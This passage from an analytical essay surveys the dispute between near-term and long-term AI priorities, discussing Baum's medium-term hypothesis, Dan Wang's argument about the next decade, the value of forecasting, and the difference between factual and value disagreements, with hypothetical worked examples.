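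Baum points out that nanotechnology researchers had the same dispute. Most wanted attention and money for existing techniques, while a minority warned of machines that would remake the world. Those machines have not arrived. This doesn't make the minority's worry foolish, but it shows that preparation for a transformative technology can go unneeded for a very long time.

### Treating the split as a mistake

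In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that both sides are wrong to see their subjects as separate. They advise people with long-term worries to look at the near term, because research directions, policies and collaborations that develop now could shape what happens much later. People with near-term worries could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

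*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by existing AI can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage. For instance, a country whose voters no longer trust anything they read would find it harder to agree on a response to a pandemic. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly argue that work on today's problems could help prevent extinction. This is plausible, but the 2022 paper proposes mechanisms without estimating the size of their effects, so a funder can't use it to work out how much long-term safety a dollar spent countering misinformation buys.

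In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) distinguish four things people may mean by "near-term" or "long-term": how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The four don't have to go together. Biased sentencing software is simple and its harm is well documented, yet it could entrench inequality for generations. The ministry's bookkeepers face AI not much better than today's, with effects that build up over fifteen years and are uncertain in detail but nowhere near extinction. Their problem is neither near-term nor long-term in the usual sense, so a debate with only two sides easily misses it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) notes that the split also makes it hard for each group to spot relevant work by the other.

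In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum tried to bring the two sides together by proposing the medium-term AI hypothesis, that an intermediate period matters from both presentist and futurist perspectives. Presentists might care about this period because issues such as discrimination and autonomous weapons will still matter then, and futurists because people will design human-level AI during it. The hypothesis is more likely to hold if today's techniques and institutions last until human-level AI arrives. If they don't, the medium term could be a "dead zone", too vague to interest presentists and too minor to interest futurists.

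Baum looked for support in four areas and found it mixed. Support was strong for governance institutions, since bodies set up early can last for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change dates from 1988, and Baum thought a similar AI body, the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France were then proposing, might prove as durable. It began work in 2020 and merged into the AI programme of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2024. Its work continues, but it was independent for only four years. Military planning also gave some support, because armed forces plan decades ahead and had already begun to study human-level AI.

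The evidence was unclear on whether AI developers, including companies, would cooperate instead of cutting corners to be first. For companies, the answer depended on whether research towards human-level AI would make money along the way. If it did, the profit motive would make the research harder to govern, and the problem would begin well before human-level AI existed. Six years later, OpenAI and Anthropic are earning billions from systems they also regard as steps towards much more capable ones. Revenue isn't profit, but it creates the incentive Baum worried about, so this part of his hypothesis looks stronger now than when he wrote it.

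Baum (2018) suggested that people who want AI to benefit society should stop arguing over dates and work on what helps in both the near and long term, such as persuading more researchers to care about the effects of their work. That's good advice for a first project, but once the shared projects are funded, someone still has to choose between retraining bookkeepers and studying how to control a superintelligence.

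### Wang's complaint about the next ten years

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, thinks people are already neglecting the medium term. In *2025 letter*, Wang (2025) describes moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area and hearing at parties that nobody needs to worry about manufacturing or climate change because AI will solve them. People "start losing interest in problems of the next five or ten years", he writes, because they expect superintelligence to have changed everything by then. He finds it odd that effective altruists, once known for focusing on the very long run, are now so concerned with AI in the next year.

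Wang blames the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined as a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. If the first laboratory to build superintelligence wins everything, only the speed of AI development matters. Wang doubts that the first would win everything, because Chinese developers are not years behind American ones and would probably follow soon after. He is more interested in which country will be able to use AI widely. That takes electricity, factories, and changes to law and regulation, and he thinks the American laboratories have given little serious thought to these. China's electricity generating capacity was a third of America's in 2000 and more than two and a half times America's in 2024.

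Events in the year after Wang wrote gave considerable support to the case for urgency. He had mentioned that the AI 2027 team was pushing its dates later, but during 2026 the team moved them earlier again. OpenAI went from its first "High" cybersecurity rating to its first "Critical" one in seven months. Hospitals with vulnerable software faced a real emergency, and anyone who had dismissed near-term AI as hype would have been badly prepared for it.

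Fast progress is a weaker objection to the rest of Wang's argument. It makes an early arrival of advanced AI more likely, but it doesn't make arriving first decisive, and a lead of a few months may not keep a rival from catching up. The slow work is also still necessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect an intelligence explosion, would leave to future AI only the problems it could solve quickly. A power station takes years to approve and build even if software designs it in an afternoon, and China took 24 years to build its lead in generation. Much of what an early arrival would depend on therefore has to happen in Wang's "next five or ten years."

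His evidence is thin, though. He offers conversations and one widely read scenario, from a city that he calls insular, and doesn't try to count how many people have abandoned which problems. Toby Ord similarly suspects that people who work on AI risk neglect slow projects, but this is also an impression.

### The case against forecasting

A person can accept that distant change matters and still think too much effort goes into forecasting. Some sceptics of long-range prediction make this complaint. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) cite as examples the philosopher Margaret Boden, who distrusts such long-term thinking altogether, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 deliberately limited his estimates of AI's economic effects to ten years.

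Another version of the dispute concerns whether people act on forecasts. Six months before the Challenger disaster, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned his managers in a memo of a catastrophe involving loss of life. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous. They had correctly forecast the failure and its cause in time. Price recounts how NASA officials objected and the company's managers overruled the engineers. A more accurate forecast would not have saved the crew. The American government likewise let its stock of masks run down before Covid-19, despite its own analysts' pandemic scenarios.

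Defenders of forecasting can point to technological forecasts that changed decisions. In the 1990s, programmers warned that software that stored years as two digits would fail in 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But the programmers knew the cause and the exact date, so this was a much easier forecast than any about AI. Critics still dispute how much of the spending was necessary, because some countries that spent far less also had few problems.

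A more troubling complaint is that a forecast can have too much influence. In his letter, Wang suggests that belief in a decisive strategic advantage helps to explain the semiconductor export controls that the Biden administration imposed on China in 2022. The controls might push Chinese companies to develop their own chips, but that barely matters if someone will win the competition within a few years. If he is right, a long-range forecast that nobody could check had a very large effect on policy. Fisher and Severini describe a similar danger on a larger scale. Governments and companies that believe human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first, and their race may bring it about.

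How much a forecast is worth can be worked out before anyone makes it. Take the ministry's invented curriculum again, which is worth its 20 million at any probability above 20%. Officials put the chance at 30%, and a forecasting study has a one in three chance of lowering their estimate to 10% and a two in three chance of raising it to 40%. Without the study they would spend the 20 million. With it, they would skip the curriculum a third of the time, at an expected loss of 10 million, so the average cost is

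⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 20 ≈ 16.7 million

The study is therefore worth up to about 3.3 million. All of that value comes from the one result that would change their plan.

Critics can fairly test any forecasting project by asking its customers beforehand what result would change their plans. Many AI forecasts would probably fail, including most bets on which company will lead a ranking at the end of the year. Defenders can answer that the test is too narrow for public forecasts, because thousands of readers face different decisions, and a date that doesn't change a ministry's plans may persuade a student to change courses. Published forecasts also let people see who was wrong. Wang complains that the AI 2027 team put important context in footnotes and chose a year earlier than its own median, and he could make the second complaint only because the team had published its median.

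### Theories of history

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think much of the argument about AI is really about history. They divide people into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics, who doubt it. The most confident transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while the most confident skeptics think long-range predictions about technology are meaningless or not worth prioritizing.

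The clearest case is the disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but the next one rises more steeply, so progress as a whole is exponential. Modis thinks progress as a whole also follows an S-curve, and that we are near the middle of it. More data about AI won't easily show who is right, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it starts to approach its ceiling. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

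Both sides' records give reason for caution. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal output and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but use in the United States has reached about 92%.

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a side has to answer three questions that science can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and how anyone would recognise it, how far ahead technological predictions can sensibly go, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They are right that people often answer these from temperament and present the answer as expertise. But evidence can help with these questions more than they claim. The ministry needs to know whether software can keep a firm's accounts,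 not whether it is truly intelligent. And researchers have measured how far ahead some kinds of forecast stay accurate.

Answering the question about innovation takes measurements of AI as well as a theory of history. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time, or grow by about 5.5% a year, to keep progress steady. Whether progress speeds up then depends on whether AI adds more than that to what researchers can do. If programmers' 30% gain in software releases carried over to all research, a one-time gain of that size would offset about five years of the decline. Further gains of that size every few years would be enough to speed progress up.

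A person's position in the dispute over history doesn't reliably predict whether they favor near-term or long-term work. A transformationalist may work on racial bias because she thinks biased systems will soon run everything. A skeptic who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, has good reason to start a fifteen-year reform of vocational training.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

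Better evidence would settle some of these disputes but not others. In a hypothetical example, a funder can either prevent a harm that will affect a million people this year or, for the same cost, remove a danger that may affect a billion people in twenty years. Four advisers differ in how likely they think the danger is and in how much they discount a benefit for each year of delay.

| Adviser | Chance of the danger | Yearly discount | People helped now | Value of removing the danger, in people helped now | Choice |
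|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% | 1 million | 10 million | Later danger |
| B | 1% | 3.5% | 1 million | 5 million | Later danger |
| C | 1% | 15% | 1 million | 0.6 million | Present harm |
| D | 0.05% | 0% | 1 million | 0.5 million | Present harm |

C and D give the same advice, but only D disagrees with A about the facts. Good evidence that the chance was 1% would persuade D to prioritize the later danger, but not C, who already believes it and cares less about people helped later. An adviser who accepts the 1% chance has to discount future benefits by more than about 12% a year to prioritize the present harm, far above the 3.5% that the British Treasury uses.

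A might also change her mind without changing the figures in either column. If the same money could remove only a twentieth of the later danger, its value would fall from 10 million to half a million. How much of the danger the money can remove is also a factual question, and it is close to the complaint that distant risks are too abstract to act on. People who argue about the likelihood of a catastrophe often skip this question, though it can matter just as much.

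Baum's ethical futurists and their critics disagree most about how much to value people who don't exist yet. This disagreement matters less the sooner a catastrophe might happen. If AI might cause one within twenty years, most of its victims are already alive, so a presentist, who cares only about living people, has nearly as much reason to worry as a futurist. If the danger is two centuries away, only the futurist has reason to worry. Forecasts of earlier danger have therefore reduced the moral disagreement, but people are still just as divided over whether those forecasts are right.

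The other half of Nature's complaint about executives dominating the debate is about whose harm counts, which neither the chance nor the discount rate covers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries make extinction the main fear, and gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was doing damage before language models existed. A Kenyan official could accept every number in A's row and still object that people in California drew up the table.
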